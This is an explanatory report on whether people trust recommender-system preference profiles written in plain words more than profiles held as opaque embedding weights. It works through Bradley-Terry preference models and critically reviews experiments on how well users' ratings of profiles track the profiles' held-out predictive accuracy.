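# Human trust in preference profiles stated in words and in profiles held as opaque weights

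## What is a preference profile in words, and what is one made of weights?

A preference profile is a computer system's record of one person's likes and dislikes. Film services, shops and social networks build these profiles from clicks, ratings and purchases, and use them to guess what the person will choose next. Most of these profiles consist of numbers, which this report calls "opaque weights" when they are attached to features that have no readable meaning. A system can also keep a "profile in words", made of sentences or labelled traits ("likes dry comedies, avoids war films") that the person can read and perhaps change.

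Readable profiles are appealing, and language models have made them easy to produce. But a sentence that someone recognises as true of themselves may have little to do with how the system predicts their choices, and the predictions may be good or bad regardless of the sentence. Whether people trust readable profiles more than numbers and whether they are right to are therefore separate questions, and both depend on how the system uses the numbers.

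### How a preference model learns from choices

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two or more options a person will choose. It usually learns from pairwise choices: the system shows film A and film B, the person picks one, and the system records the pick. The standard formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option has a utility, u, which is a single number for how much the person values it. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

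P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the utilities are equal and moves towards 0% or 100% as the gap widens. AI developers use the same formula when they train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

In the common linear version, utility is a sum of weights times features:

u(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + …

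The features (the x's) describe the film and are the same for everybody. The weights (the w's) are one person's profile.

In a toy model with two features, humor and action, film A scores 0.8 higher than film B on humor and 1.2 higher on action. For a person with a weight of 1.0 on humor and −0.5 on action, the utility gap is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2, which the logistic function converts to a 55% chance of choosing A. If both weights doubled, the person would still prefer A, but the chance of choosing it would rise to 60%, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses.

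Fitting adjusts the weights to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the person picks A, which the current weights gave a probability of 0.55. A simple procedure then changes each weight in proportion to how surprising the choice was (1 − 0.55 = 0.45) and how much the films differ on that feature. The humor weight rises by 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the action weight by 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54, each scaled down by a step size. The action weight rises more, even though this person may have picked A for the humor and only tolerated the action.

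A few dozen varied choices are mostly enough to show which of two features drives a person's decisions, but not which of thousands. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), the main source of evidence on readable preference models, gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would assume the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

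### Why nobody can read the weights

The features in a working system rarely have names like "humor". They come from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or an item. Items with similar content get similar lists. For their film study, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote a short text card for each film, giving its title, genres, director, cast and plot, and passed it through a network that returns 4,096 numbers. A profile fitted directly on those features would be a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number.

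Printing that list would not help the person it describes. The individual positions in an embedding generally mean nothing by themselves, because a quality such as humor corresponds to a direction that runs across many positions rather than to a single one. Rotating the whole coordinate system, and the weights to match, would change nearly every number in the profile but leave every prediction the same.

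The choices also leave most of the weights undetermined. Each participant in the film study made 20 choices, which can constrain at most 20 directions in a space of 4,096. Along the remaining 4,076, the weights could take any value without fitting the choices any worse. A default in the fitting procedure, typically a pull towards zero, sets the weights along those directions. Someone who decoded the list would therefore be reading those defaults along with the evidence about the person.

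A shorter list of weights is just as opaque as a long one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a model that learns one set of features from many people's choices and then describes each new person by a short list of weights on those features, which makes learning about somebody new much faster. Each feature may well correspond to a criterion that people use, but it has no label. In recommender systems that represent each user by an embedding, the profile is also hard to correct. Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* that a user who dislikes the results cannot edit the embedding, and would have to change their history of clicks and ratings substantially to shift it.

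Names alone might not be enough either. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, describe a mismatch between the numerical models inside such systems and the qualitative way people think about what they want. People can easily tell an interviewer that they would like more holiday, but they find it hard to say that 30 days are worth 2.5 times as much to them as 28. A profile that reports "humor: 0.60" has a readable label, but most people could neither confirm nor dispute the number.

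### The case for profiles that people can inspect

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), by Radlinski, Balog and three colleagues at Google, makes the best-known argument for replacing such numbers with text. It proposes that recommender systems represent each user by a "scrutable" summary, meaning one short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. The literature review in *SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific articles, traces this approach to *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019), which filled sentence templates with tags a person liked or disliked. More recent systems have a language model write the profile from reviews, ratings or viewing history.

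The plainest reason to put a profile in words is that users can inspect it. They can see what the system goes by and object to criteria they would rather it did not use. The most direct benefit is that they can correct it. A passing interest can fill someone's recommendations long after it has passed, and Radlinski and colleagues argue that the user could simply delete the line responsible. Users can also write down what they would like to watch more of, whatever their history suggests. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) adds cases that past behavior reveals poorly, such as a wish to avoid films in which the dog dies, or a film night with children. Wojtowicz and colleagues also discuss contesting an inference, which means disputing it with whoever relies on it. Users can do that only if they know what the inference is.

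These are arguments about what readable profiles would make possible, and they leave open whether people would make use of it. Radlinski and colleagues are frank about this. They treat it as an assumption that text takes less effort to understand and control than numbers do, and they report that users of early information-filtering systems, when they could amend their own profiles, failed to improve the results. (They suspect that those systems' reliance on keywords was partly to blame, which is possible, but in 2022 it was still a guess.)

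### Three ways of putting a profile into words

Two profiles can look alike on the screen but relate differently to the model's predictions. "Faithfulness" is researchers' term for how well the words describe what determines those predictions. How the words connect to the predictor determines what a reader can take on trust and what somebody has to test.

In one design, the predictor takes free text as its input. In a system built by Ramos and colleagues, a language model condenses a person's reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens (somewhat fewer words), and a smaller language model reads the profile together with the title of a film or the name of a hotel and predicts the rating. The predictor receives no user number or hidden vector, so nothing about the person can affect the prediction except through the text. But the predictor is still a neural network, and it may not interpret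 the text as the person does. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found that rewriting a romance lover's profile as a crime lover's raised the predicted ratings of all genres about equally and left the ranking unchanged. In one of the ranking methods that Zhou and colleagues tested, a request to see less of a topic moved films on that topic up the list. Trust in this kind of profile therefore has to come from checking that edits have the effects a reader would expect.

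A named dimension is a direction in the embedding space paired with a label in plain language, such as "humor intensity". To find such directions, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons why people might choose one film over another, condense those reasons into ten labelled dimensions, and judge pairs of films on each. For each dimension, a regression then found the direction in the embedding that best reproduced the judgements. The preference model uses a person's weights on the ten dimensions and ignores everything else in the embedding. A reader can follow the arithmetic, which multiplies each weight by the difference between the films on that dimension, adds the results, and applies the logistic function. The reader would still need to check whether the direction labelled "humor intensity" tracks what the person calls humor, and whether the words describe the weights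 precisely enough.

In the third design, the summary is written afterwards and the model doesn't use it to make predictions. A service might rank films with user embeddings and separately ask a language model to describe the user from the same viewing history. The description could be entirely true of the person and bear no relation to the ranking, because nothing in the design connects the two. Radlinski and colleagues make a related complaint about most explanations of individual recommendations, which they regard as after-the-fact justifications that often capture only a simplified version of what the algorithm does. Readers may recognise themselves in the summary, but that can't count in favour of the predictions until someone has compared the summary with the model directly.

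Deployed systems mix these designs. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable list of interests that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, the system checks them against events in the user's history, and the user sees a ranked selection. The listed interests help to fetch and rank posts, and a user's additions and deletions take precedence over later inferences. But the list is part of a larger recommender, and the paper explicitly does not claim that it shows everything the system has learned. The paper also distinguishes legibility from steerability. An interest list is "legible" if people can judge whether its entries fit them, and recommendations are "steerable" through it if accepted edits measurably change them.

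### The same words, opposite predictions

Even with named dimensions, where words and predictions are most closely linked, a readable profile can omit the detail that determines the prediction. In the two-film example, the person with weights of 1.0 on humor and −0.5 on action had a 55% chance of choosing A. If a second person has the same action weight but only 0.6 on humor, the utility gap becomes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.12, and the chance of choosing A falls to 47%, so the model predicts B. A system that turns weights into phrases could describe both people as "likes humor, is not into action."

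For this pair of films, the prediction flips at a humor weight of 0.75, and the sentence doesn't specify which side of 0.75 a person falls on. The two profiles disagree whenever the funnier film's lead in action is between 1.2 and 2 times its lead in humor, and they agree outside that range. The sentence is therefore a good guide to easy choices, but it doesn't help predict choices where liking humor and disliking action affect the choice about equally.

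The weights are invented, but real systems do this kind of rounding. The film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues used five phrases, including "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "like" and "love", and each covered about a fifth of the values that occurred on its dimension. The template sentences of Balog and colleagues also left out information. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier one, the recommender also used tag weights that the sentences did not contain. Finer phrases would each cover a narrower range, but people might not be able to tell apart the shades of liking they describe.

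### What studies of trust measure

"People trust the profile" can mean several things, and experiments on the subject measure at least four.

The simplest method is to ask people to rate a profile. Guo and colleagues showed 393 users the interests on their lists and collected 7,261 ratings, about 88.5% of which marked the interest as accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead showed each participant two profiles and asked which they preferred and how strongly, on a six-point scale. The two designs measure different things, because a person can prefer one profile to another while thinking both are poor.

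Endorsement is a person's judgement that a profile of them, or a prediction about them, is accurate. Participants rate a profile as a whole description, but they rate a prediction on a particular case, where they see two options and the model's guess at which one they would choose. In the film example, the same sentence describes both weightings, so a rating of the profile could not distinguish them. A rating of the prediction could, because one model predicts that the participant would choose film A and the other predicts film B.

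Reliance is the behavior of acting on a prediction, for instance by watching the recommended film without looking further or by letting the system choose. It can differ from a person's opinion of the profile, since people may ignore recommendations from a profile they call accurate or follow, out of habit, those from a profile they think little of. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured preference between profiles and endorsement of predictions, but not reliance.

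Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's choices that the model predicts correctly, counting only choices that weren't used to fit it. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. With 20 choices, a researcher can fit the model on 19, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each choice. A coin toss would score 50% on average. Each choice is worth five percentage points, which makes the result for a single person coarse, so studies average over many participants.

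Endorsement and held-out accuracy can differ even when the person has not misjudged the profile. Radlinski and colleagues note that what people say they prefer can be inconsistent with what they select. A summary that fits someone's behavior may therefore strike them as wrong, and a summary of what they sincerely want may predict their choices badly. Pommeranz and colleagues add that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so reading a profile may change the preference it was meant to describe. Overtrust is trust in a profile or prediction beyond what its accuracy warrants, which is narrower than a mismatch between endorsement and accuracy. To detect it, a study needs held-out accuracy and one of the other three measures for the same profiles.

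## Do people prefer profiles built from named dimensions and endorse their predictions?

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured held-out accuracy, preference between profiles and endorsement of predictions in the same people, so their preprint can show whether the three are related. They ran an experiment in each of two domains, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. In both, participants preferred profiles that took their feedback into account, and they rated the predictions of the method's models as more accurate than those of the comparison models. For films, though, the preferred profiles predicted barely better than the alternatives. No participant in either experiment compared a profile in words with opaque weights, though a quick reading of the abstract could suggest otherwise.

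### Finding ten dimensions without asking anyone

The method, called "weights to words", first determines which dimensions a profile may contain, in five stages that use no human choices.

The first stage samples 100 pairs of films, some close together in the embedding space and some far apart, so that the reasons for choosing between them vary. In the second, a language model (Qwen3-32B) lists five reasons why someone might pick each film of a pair over the other, for a total of about 1,000. Under the prompt's rules, the reasons must describe general tastes, such as an attraction to slow-building tension, and can't mention the particular films. Remarks about quality, such as better acting, are also excluded because they don't count as tastes.

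The same model then merges the reasons into roughly 50 recurring themes and condenses the themes into dimensions. Each dimension gets a name, a description of its low and high ends, and a sketch of the kind of person who would prefer each end. A dimension has to be a single quality that a film can have more or less of. Humor and horror are therefore separate dimensions instead of two ends of one, so a profile can describe someone who enjoys both.

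The fourth stage scores every film on every dimension. The language model compares two films at a time and decides which is, say, funnier, or that the difference is negligible. Each film goes through about 30 comparisons. The model makes each comparison twice, with the films in reverse order the second time, and the pipeline discards any result that changes with the order. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the remaining results into one score per film. The same formula models a person's choices, with the preferred film as the "winner" instead of the funnier one.

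In the fifth stage, a regression finds a direction in the embedding space that reproduces the scores. The data are again too few for 4,096 coordinates, so the regression includes a penalty that favors small coefficients, and the direction labelled "humor intensity" is one estimate among many possible ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked each fitted direction against a simpler one, which runs from the average low-scoring option to the average high-scoring option. The cosine between the two (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated) ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 for films and from 0.72 to 0.83 for moral dilemmas, where the corpus was larger, at 300 actions.

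For each domain, the experiments used only the ten dimensions along which the options varied most. The film dimensions were emotional depth, action intensity, humor intensity, historical authenticity, suspense and atmosphere, science-fiction or fantasy worldbuilding, survival and stress, visual spectacle, adventure scope, and family-friendly content. The moral dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity, and preference for structure.

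These lists limit what any profile can express. The text card for each film included the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten film dimensions covers either. Someone who will watch anything with a favorite actor would still get a profile about action, humor and spectacle, and feedback could not add the actor to it.

### How much of the embedding the dimensions capture

The ten film dimensions capture 14.6% of the variation between pairs of films in the embedding space, and the ten moral dimensions capture 15.1% of the variation between actions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the maximum that any ten directions could capture, which is about 31% for films and 26% for actions. The film dimensions reach 46.8% of that maximum and the moral dimensions 57.8%. Ten random directions would capture about 0.24%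 of the variation on average (10/4,096).

This kind of coverage weakly indicates how well a model predicts choices. Text cards can differ in names, settings and phrasing that don't matter to the viewer, and a set of directions that captures those differences has higher coverage as a result.

The paper also scores each dimension's independence from 0 (redundant) to 1 (uncorrelated with the others). The scores averaged 0.84 for films and 0.88 for dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues built two further sets, of 15 dimensions each, that they did not test on people. The set for wines did about as well (17.2% coverage), but the set for answers written by language models did much worse, with 6.2% coverage and an average independence of 0.54. In that set, "practicality" and "authenticity", for instance, were largely predictable from the other dimensions. The method looks weakest in the domain closest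 to the training of language models, at least by these measures.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues extracted readable features from seven existing datasets of human judgments, instead of starting from reasons that a language model thinks up. A small number of these features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict.

### From choices and corrections to weights

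The system then projects the difference between each pair's two embeddings onto the ten directions and fits ten weights to the person's choices in the usual way. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this "domain projection".

Two of the three groups in each experiment also gave feedback. After each choice, the page listed the three dimensions on which the two options differed most (relative to each dimension's usual range), with a guess such as "You love action intensity" or "You aren't into humor intensity". The guess depended only on the current pair. Someone who had picked an action film over a comedy could see both statements, even after choosing a comedy a minute earlier.

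In the affirm-or-remove group, participants could accept or delete each statement. In the choose-a-level group, they could move each one to any of the five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love", with the system's guess already selected.

The system turns these answers into a second estimate of the person's tastes, called the "feedback prior". Each level stands for the midpoint of the range of values that its phrase covers on that dimension. An affirmed statement counts as that number, and a deleted one counts as zero. The system then averages these numbers over every time the dimension came up to get its feedback value.

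Suppose that "love" counts as 1.2, "like" as 0.5 and "aren't into" as −0.5, and that the guesses about humor after four of the choices were "love", "like", "love" and "aren't into". If a participant affirms the first three and deletes the fourth, the deleted guess counts as 0 and the average is (1.2 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0)/4 = 0.73. In the other group, where participants can choose a level, the same person could reverse the fourth guess by changing it to "like", which would raise the average to 0.85.

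A participant who affirms everything gets an average of 0.6. This feedback adds no information, because the guesses follow from the participant's choices and the system could have computed the average without it. Participants in the affirm-or-remove group therefore added information beyond their choices only through their deletions.

The system then rescales the ten feedback values so that, taken together, they are as large as the weights fitted from choices alone, and it fits the weights again. The final weights w minimize

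−Σ log P(observed choice | w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖² + (μ/2)·‖w − f‖²

where f is the list of feedback values and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The first term penalizes weights that make the person's actual choices improbable. The second pulls all weights towards zero, with strength λ. The third pulls them towards the feedback, with strength μ, and setting μ to zero leaves the feedback out.

The compromise depends heavily on the size of μ. If the choices alone favor a humor weight of 0.2, the feedback value is 0.7, and the choices pull with a strength of 1, the compromise is roughly (1 × 0.2 + μ × 0.7)/(1 + μ). A μ of 0.1 gives 0.25, close to the choices. A μ of 2 gives 0.53, closer to the feedback. In the experiments, μ was 2.0 for dilemmas and 1.0 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose these values to give cautious previews, without tuning them for accuracy, and later concluded that both were too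 high.

### What participants did

The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and received $3.75 for a session that typically lasted 14 minutes (dilemmas) or 10 minutes (films). Each session opened with five practice questions. Each question showed one dimension with its definition and asked which of two options had more of it. The page then marked the answer right or wrong according to the language model's scores. Participants therefore had brief training in what the labels meant before they saw a profile, which users of a real service would probably not get.

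Participants then made 20 choices. For films, the question was "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" In the other domain, participants judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. One group in each domain only made choices and saw no dimensions while doing so. The other two groups also gave feedback in the ways described above.

The browser then fitted two models to each participant's answers. In the feedback groups, both used the ten named dimensions, and only one of them used the feedback. In the choice-only group, one model used the named dimensions and the other used ten random directions, the same ten for everybody. The paper tested three pre-registered hypotheses about each pair of models:

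- **Accuracy.** The method's model has a higher held-out accuracy on the participant's 20 choices than the comparison model.
- **Profile preference.** Participants who see the two profiles side by side find the method's profile more accurate. They answered on a six-point scale that ran from one profile being much better to the other being much better.
- **Prediction endorsement.** Participants rate the method's prediction as more accurate. They saw one prediction from each model, each on a different pair of options, and answered "How accurate is our prediction?" on a six-point scale.

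The paper leaves the choice-only group out of the profile comparison because random directions have no names, so the second profile would have contained nothing readable.

### The results in both domains

Wojtowicz and colleagues report two sets of accuracy figures. The "as shown" figures use the settings that ran in participants' browsers. The "tuned" figures use better settings chosen afterwards. They picked these settings using four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been tested. Participants judged only the profiles and predictions they saw, which came from the original settings.

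Accuracy gains in the table are in percentage points, and positive values favor the method's model throughout. The one-sided p-values in brackets are corrected for multiple tests.

| Group | People | Accuracy gain, tuned | Accuracy gain, as shown | Profile preference | Prediction endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemmas** | | | | | |
| Choices only (against random directions) | 153 | +8.1 (<.0001) | +7.3 (<.0001) | not tested | +1.46 (<.0001) |
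| Affirm or remove (against no feedback) | 146 | +4.5 (<.0001) | +1.8 (.012) | +0.47 (.001) | +0.43 (.025) |
| Choose a level (against no feedback) | 151 | +2.3 (.018) | +1.1 (.149) | +0.64 (.0001) | +0.81 (.0005) |
| **Films** | | | | | |
| Choices only (against random directions) | 152 | +6.8 (<.0001) | +4.6 (.004) | not tested | +2.17 (<.0001) |
| Affirm or remove (against no feedback) | 151 | −0.7 (.836) | +0.1 (.647) | +1.07 (<.0001) | +0.70 (.002) |
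| Choose a level (against no feedback) | 146 | +2.6 (.004) | +0.5 (.647) | +1.37 (<.0001) | +0.52 (.007) |

The clearest result is that named dimensions predicted better than random ones. They raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, or about 1.6 more correct predictions out of 20, and the film experiment found a similar gain. Participants in the film experiment also rated predictions from the named dimensions 2.17 points higher on a six-point scale, by far the largest difference in endorsement in either experiment.

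Feedback improved accuracy less consistently. On dilemmas it produced gains in both groups after tuning, but the largest, +4.5, is hard to reconcile with an appendix to the paper. The appendix reports +2.5 as the best gain that a search over all participants found for this group, and describes such figures as upper bounds on the held-out value. The appendix kept λ at 0.01, while the main analysis also varied it and mostly settled on 0.001, which could explain the discrepancy.

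A weaker λ would also make the +4.5 harder to interpret. The gain is the difference between the model that participants corrected and the model without feedback, and a weaker λ lets the model without feedback overfit its 20 choices more easily. If that model got worse, the gain would grow even if the corrected model didn't improve. The paper's tables contain only the differences for human participants, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

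The learning curves are more informative about when feedback helps. Wojtowicz and colleagues refitted the models after each number of choices, using the as-shown settings. The model with feedback was much more accurate after the first few choices, but the model without it caught up as choices accumulated. This may be because the choices gradually supplied the information that people had given in words at the start. Participants compared the two profiles at the end of the session, when the difference in accuracy was smallest.

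### Preferred profiles that predicted no better

Liking and accuracy differed most clearly in the affirm-or-remove group for films. Participants preferred the profile with feedback by 1.07 points and rated its predictions 0.70 higher, but feedback had no detectable effect on accuracy. With tuned settings, accuracy changed by −0.7 points (interval very roughly −2 to +1), or about one fewer correct prediction for every seven people. With the settings participants saw, it changed by +0.1 points.

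The average of 1.07 is a little over a third of the way from indifference to "much better" if the six answers are coded from −3 to +3 with no zero. This is the natural coding, but the paper doesn't state it. Some participants must have preferred the other profile, though the overall leaning is strong.

Wojtowicz and colleagues note this separation but confine it to one cell of the table, because they compare people's judgments with the tuned accuracy figures. Participants never saw the tuned profiles. The as-shown figures measure the profiles that participants actually judged, and with those figures the separation is wider. Three of the four feedback groups show no reliable gain in accuracy, yet all four preferred the profile with feedback.

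Larger gains in accuracy also didn't go with stronger preferences. Feedback improved accuracy more on dilemmas (+1.8 and +1.1) than on films (+0.1 and +0.5), but the preference for profiles with feedback was about twice as strong on films. Four group averages are too few to support a general rule, and within each group, the participants for whom predictions improved may still have been the ones who preferred the new profile. The paper doesn't report an analysis of this, although the published data should allow one.

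The small gain from feedback among real film participants is only weak evidence that their corrections were wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who cared about two or three dimensions, made noisy choices, and gave feedback that reflected their true weights apart from a 10% rate of slips. With the as-shown settings, this feedback added 3.7 and 5.7 points on dilemmas but only 1.2 points in either film group, so even people who knew their own taste in films almost perfectly would have gained little. These figures are rough because each group had only 50 simulated participants.

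### What the profile comparison can support

According to the abstract, participants prefer the method's profiles and endorse its predictions in head-to-head comparisons. Both claims are true of the comparisons that took place, but their implications for readable profiles in general are a matter of interpretation. The points that follow are interpretations of the design, not findings of the paper.

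Both profiles in the comparison were readable. Each was shown as a bar chart of the participant's five most valued and five least valued dimensions. There were only ten dimensions, so the two charts would normally have contained the same names, but the order and length of the bars differed. The preference of 1.07 or 1.37 points was therefore for one readable profile over another, and it can't show how either would have compared with opaque weights or with no profile at all.

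Participants had also just reviewed up to 60 statements about themselves, three after each of 20 choices. Only one of the two profiles used their answers, and because μ was set high, it relied heavily on the statements they had affirmed. They may have preferred this profile because it described them better, because they recognised statements they had just affirmed, or because they liked seeing that their corrections had counted. Some control over a system can raise trust in it regardless of the result. The experiment had no condition that could separate these explanations, such as a profile based on another participant's feedback.

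The same concern applies to the stronger preference for film profiles. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that tastes in films are easier to put into words than moral priorities, which is plausible. But they also report that the film setting of μ moved the weights too far towards the feedback, because the film dimensions have a different scale from the moral ones. The film profiles may therefore have contained more of what participants had said about themselves, so a setting that did little for accuracy could have helped to make the profiles popular.

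The two fitting methods may also produce different-looking charts, whatever the participant says. Even a person who affirmed every statement would have seen two different profiles, one based only on a regression and one pulled towards an average over the choices. An average tends to be steadier than a regression that fits ten weights to 20 noisy data points, so some of the preference could be for a chart with fewer odd entries, such as a strong aversion to family films that rests on two or three choices. The paper does not report how often participants deleted or changed a statement, which would help to judge this.

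Other evidence that people like named dimensions is thin. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), all three participants recognised profiles learned from their behavior and would rather adjust six labelled sliders than a checklist of individual techniques. That is encouraging for sliders, but the sample is very small, and both formats were readable, so the result doesn't show whether people prefer readable profiles to opaque ones.

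### What the prediction ratings can support

The ratings of predictions come closer to a comparison between readable and opaque models, because in the choice-only groups one model used named dimensions and the other used directions without names. But participants saw only a pair of options with the predicted one highlighted. They saw no reasons or weights, and they weren't told which kind of model had made the prediction. So the named dimensions can't have been rated higher because people read an explanation and found it convincing.

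A simpler explanation is that people rated the prediction by asking themselves which option they would choose. The rating would then be much like a twenty-first choice, and the more accurate model would get better ratings. This fits the choice-only groups well, where large gains in accuracy came with large gains in endorsement. That result is encouraging for the method and suggests that endorsement of predictions shown on their own can follow accuracy, but it does not show that readability adds anything.

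The results from the film groups that gave feedback are harder to explain this way. If two models disagree on a share d of all pairs, and the first is right on a share q of those, its overall accuracy is higher by d × (2q − 1). If the models disagreed on, say, 20% of pairs, a gain of 0.1 percentage points would make q about 50.3%, which is close to chance. Participants should then have rated the two models' predictions about equally, but they favored the model with feedback by 0.70 and 0.52 rating points.

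The choice of pairs may be responsible. The page chose pairs the participant had not seen, giving priority to those on which the models disagreed and, among these, to those on which either model was most confident. These pairs differ from the 20 used to measure accuracy, and feedback may have helped more on them. The selection could also have favored the model with feedback if that model was usually the more confident one, but the paper doesn't report which model was. Another possibility is that affirming and correcting in earlier rounds made participants more generous towards predictions that agreed with what they had said. These explanations are difficult to separate because each person rated only one prediction per model.

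The choice of baseline is a bigger limitation. Ten random directions are a useful control, because they show that the gain doesn't come merely from reducing 4,096 numbers to ten. But they preserve so little of the difference between two films that they are about the weakest opaque model anyone could have chosen.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did build a stronger one by fitting the same kind of model to the ten principal components, which are as unreadable as random directions but capture the most variation possible. The named dimensions predicted somewhat better than the principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The film result is a good one for the named dimensions, because they capture only about half as much of the variation between films. But participants never rated predictions from the principal components. If their ratings follow accuracy, there is little reason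 to expect that they would have favored the named dimensions on films.

The paper also does not compare its results with those of a model fitted to all 4,096 numbers with a suitable penalty. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the choice-only result as an improvement over ordinary preference learning, but the random projection had already discarded most of the information available to the model in that comparison. Neither the accuracy tests nor the ratings included a standard opaque profile of the kind a recommender might use.

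## Do people recognise themselves in profiles written by language models?

People mostly recognise themselves in these profiles. In studies from 2025 and 2026, they gave high ratings to descriptions that language models had written from their listening or viewing histories, emails or chats. In the one study that also showed participants other people's profiles, they rated their own higher. These profiles are free text or short labels, so they can include details that the ten fixed dimensions of Wojtowicz and colleagues leave out, such as a fondness for one artist.

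The high ratings may not mean that the profiles are accurate. Only one of these studies compared people's ratings with their behavior, and it found a weak link. None of the studies asked people to compare a readable profile with an opaque one.

### Telling one's own taste from a stranger's

The most informative test comes from the music-streaming company Deezer. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had 64 of the company's employees rate descriptions of their own musical taste. The researchers chose 15 tracks from the most-played songs by each person's most-played artists, so that one album on repeat wouldn't fill the list. They gave a language model the tracks with their play counts, genres, countries and release years, and asked it to write one short paragraph about the listener's taste without dwelling on names. Three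 models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each did this for four periods of listening history, from 30 days to a year, which made 12 profiles per person.

Each employee saw these 12 profiles mixed in random order with five decoys, which described other listeners, and rated how well each one matched their taste on a seven-point scale. They rated their own profiles higher than the decoys, so the profiles contained some information specific to them. High ratings alone could not have shown this, because people also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

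The test was fairly easy, though. The decoys came from random users, so a metal fan might only have had to reject a paragraph about Latin pop. Since 12 of the 17 paragraphs described the same person's listening, a decoy could also stand out by not matching the rest. Using decoys from listeners with similar tastes would test how finely the profiles distinguish people.

The language model used affected the ratings, but the length of the listening history had no detectable effect. Llama's profiles scored highest. Sguerra and colleagues think this is probably because the models write in different styles. Llama wrote the longest profiles (638 characters on average, against 396 for Gemini) and, despite instructions not to, often named artists and tracks, which some participants liked.

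One listener's ratings show how much the wording can matter. The three models each wrote a paragraph based on the same 15 tracks from this person's 90-day history, and the person rated the paragraphs 4, 4 and 7. Gemini's paragraph, which got the 7, suggested that the person used some of the music for sleep or relaxation. Llama's paragraph also mentioned calming music, but one of its two examples was an instrumental cover of a Calvin Harris dance track.

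The analysis makes it hard to tell whether people recognised themselves better in Llama's profiles or just liked how Llama writes. Sguerra and colleagues subtracted each person's median rating of the decoys from their other ratings. This corrects for people who rate everything generously, but someone who enjoys long paragraphs full of artists' names would still rate Llama's profiles higher, whoever they described. The statistical test also apparently included the decoys, since its degrees of freedom imply 1,088 ratings, which is 64 × 17. Comparing each model's profiles with decoys by the same model would separate the two explanations.

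People with narrow tastes gave their profiles higher ratings, as one would expect when 15 tracks have to represent everything someone plays. Ratings were lower for profiles based on more rap and higher for those based on more metal, even after adjusting for age, breadth of taste and long-term genre preferences. These genre differences are tentative because the study had only 64 participants.

### Better-liked profiles recommended only slightly better

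Sguerra and colleagues then used the profiles to recommend music. A neural network placed each profile and each track's description in a shared embedding space and ranked the tracks by how close they were to the profile. Each person's candidates were 10 tracks they had played, which were not used to write the profile, and 1,000 they had not played. The main score was the share of the 10 played tracks that reached the top ten.

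Among profiles written by Llama and Gemini, those that people rated higher led to slightly better recommendations. DeepSeek's profiles showed no such relationship. People who mostly played popular tracks got better recommendations but did not rate their profiles any higher. A longer listening history improved the recommendations from Gemini's and DeepSeek's profiles but had no reliable effect on ratings. The improvement is partly an artefact, because the test tracks came from the whole year.

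People may have judged their profiles well despite the weak correlation. Each person's score is coarse because it is based on ten tracks, and it also depends on how well the network interprets the text. Noise from either source would hide some of the relationship between a good description and good recommendations. Still, a company that chose profiles by user ratings could not count on getting the ones that produce the best recommendations.

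Sguerra and colleagues suggest that services could generate one profile for users to read and another for the recommender to use. They worry that people who don't recognise themselves in a profile tuned for recommendation may lose trust in the system. Separate profiles might prevent that, but users would then read a summary that the recommender doesn't use. That seems fine for a year-in-review feature but a bad idea for a page where users are supposed to correct the system.

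### What a label for three videos can show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), nearly all of them at Google, report a much larger survey on a narrower question in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*. They surveyed thousands of US users of a video platform that serves billions of people. A language model wrote a short label for each group of similar videos in a person's recent history. The survey showed three videos from one group and asked whether the respondent remembered watching them. Only those who said yes rated the label. More than 80% of them said it summarised the videos "very" or "extremely" closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more videos on the topic.

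Respondents rated how closely a description fit the three videos on the screen, which requires no self-knowledge. A stranger could judge whether "bengali tv shows" covers three titles. The 80% figure therefore shows that a language model can caption a group of videos well, which is useful but doesn't amount to describing a person. The question about wanting more videos comes closer to a preference, though it measures what people say they would like to watch rather than what they watch.

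The filter probably raised both figures, because people are more likely to forget videos they cared little about, and labels based on those videos are most likely to seem wrong to them.

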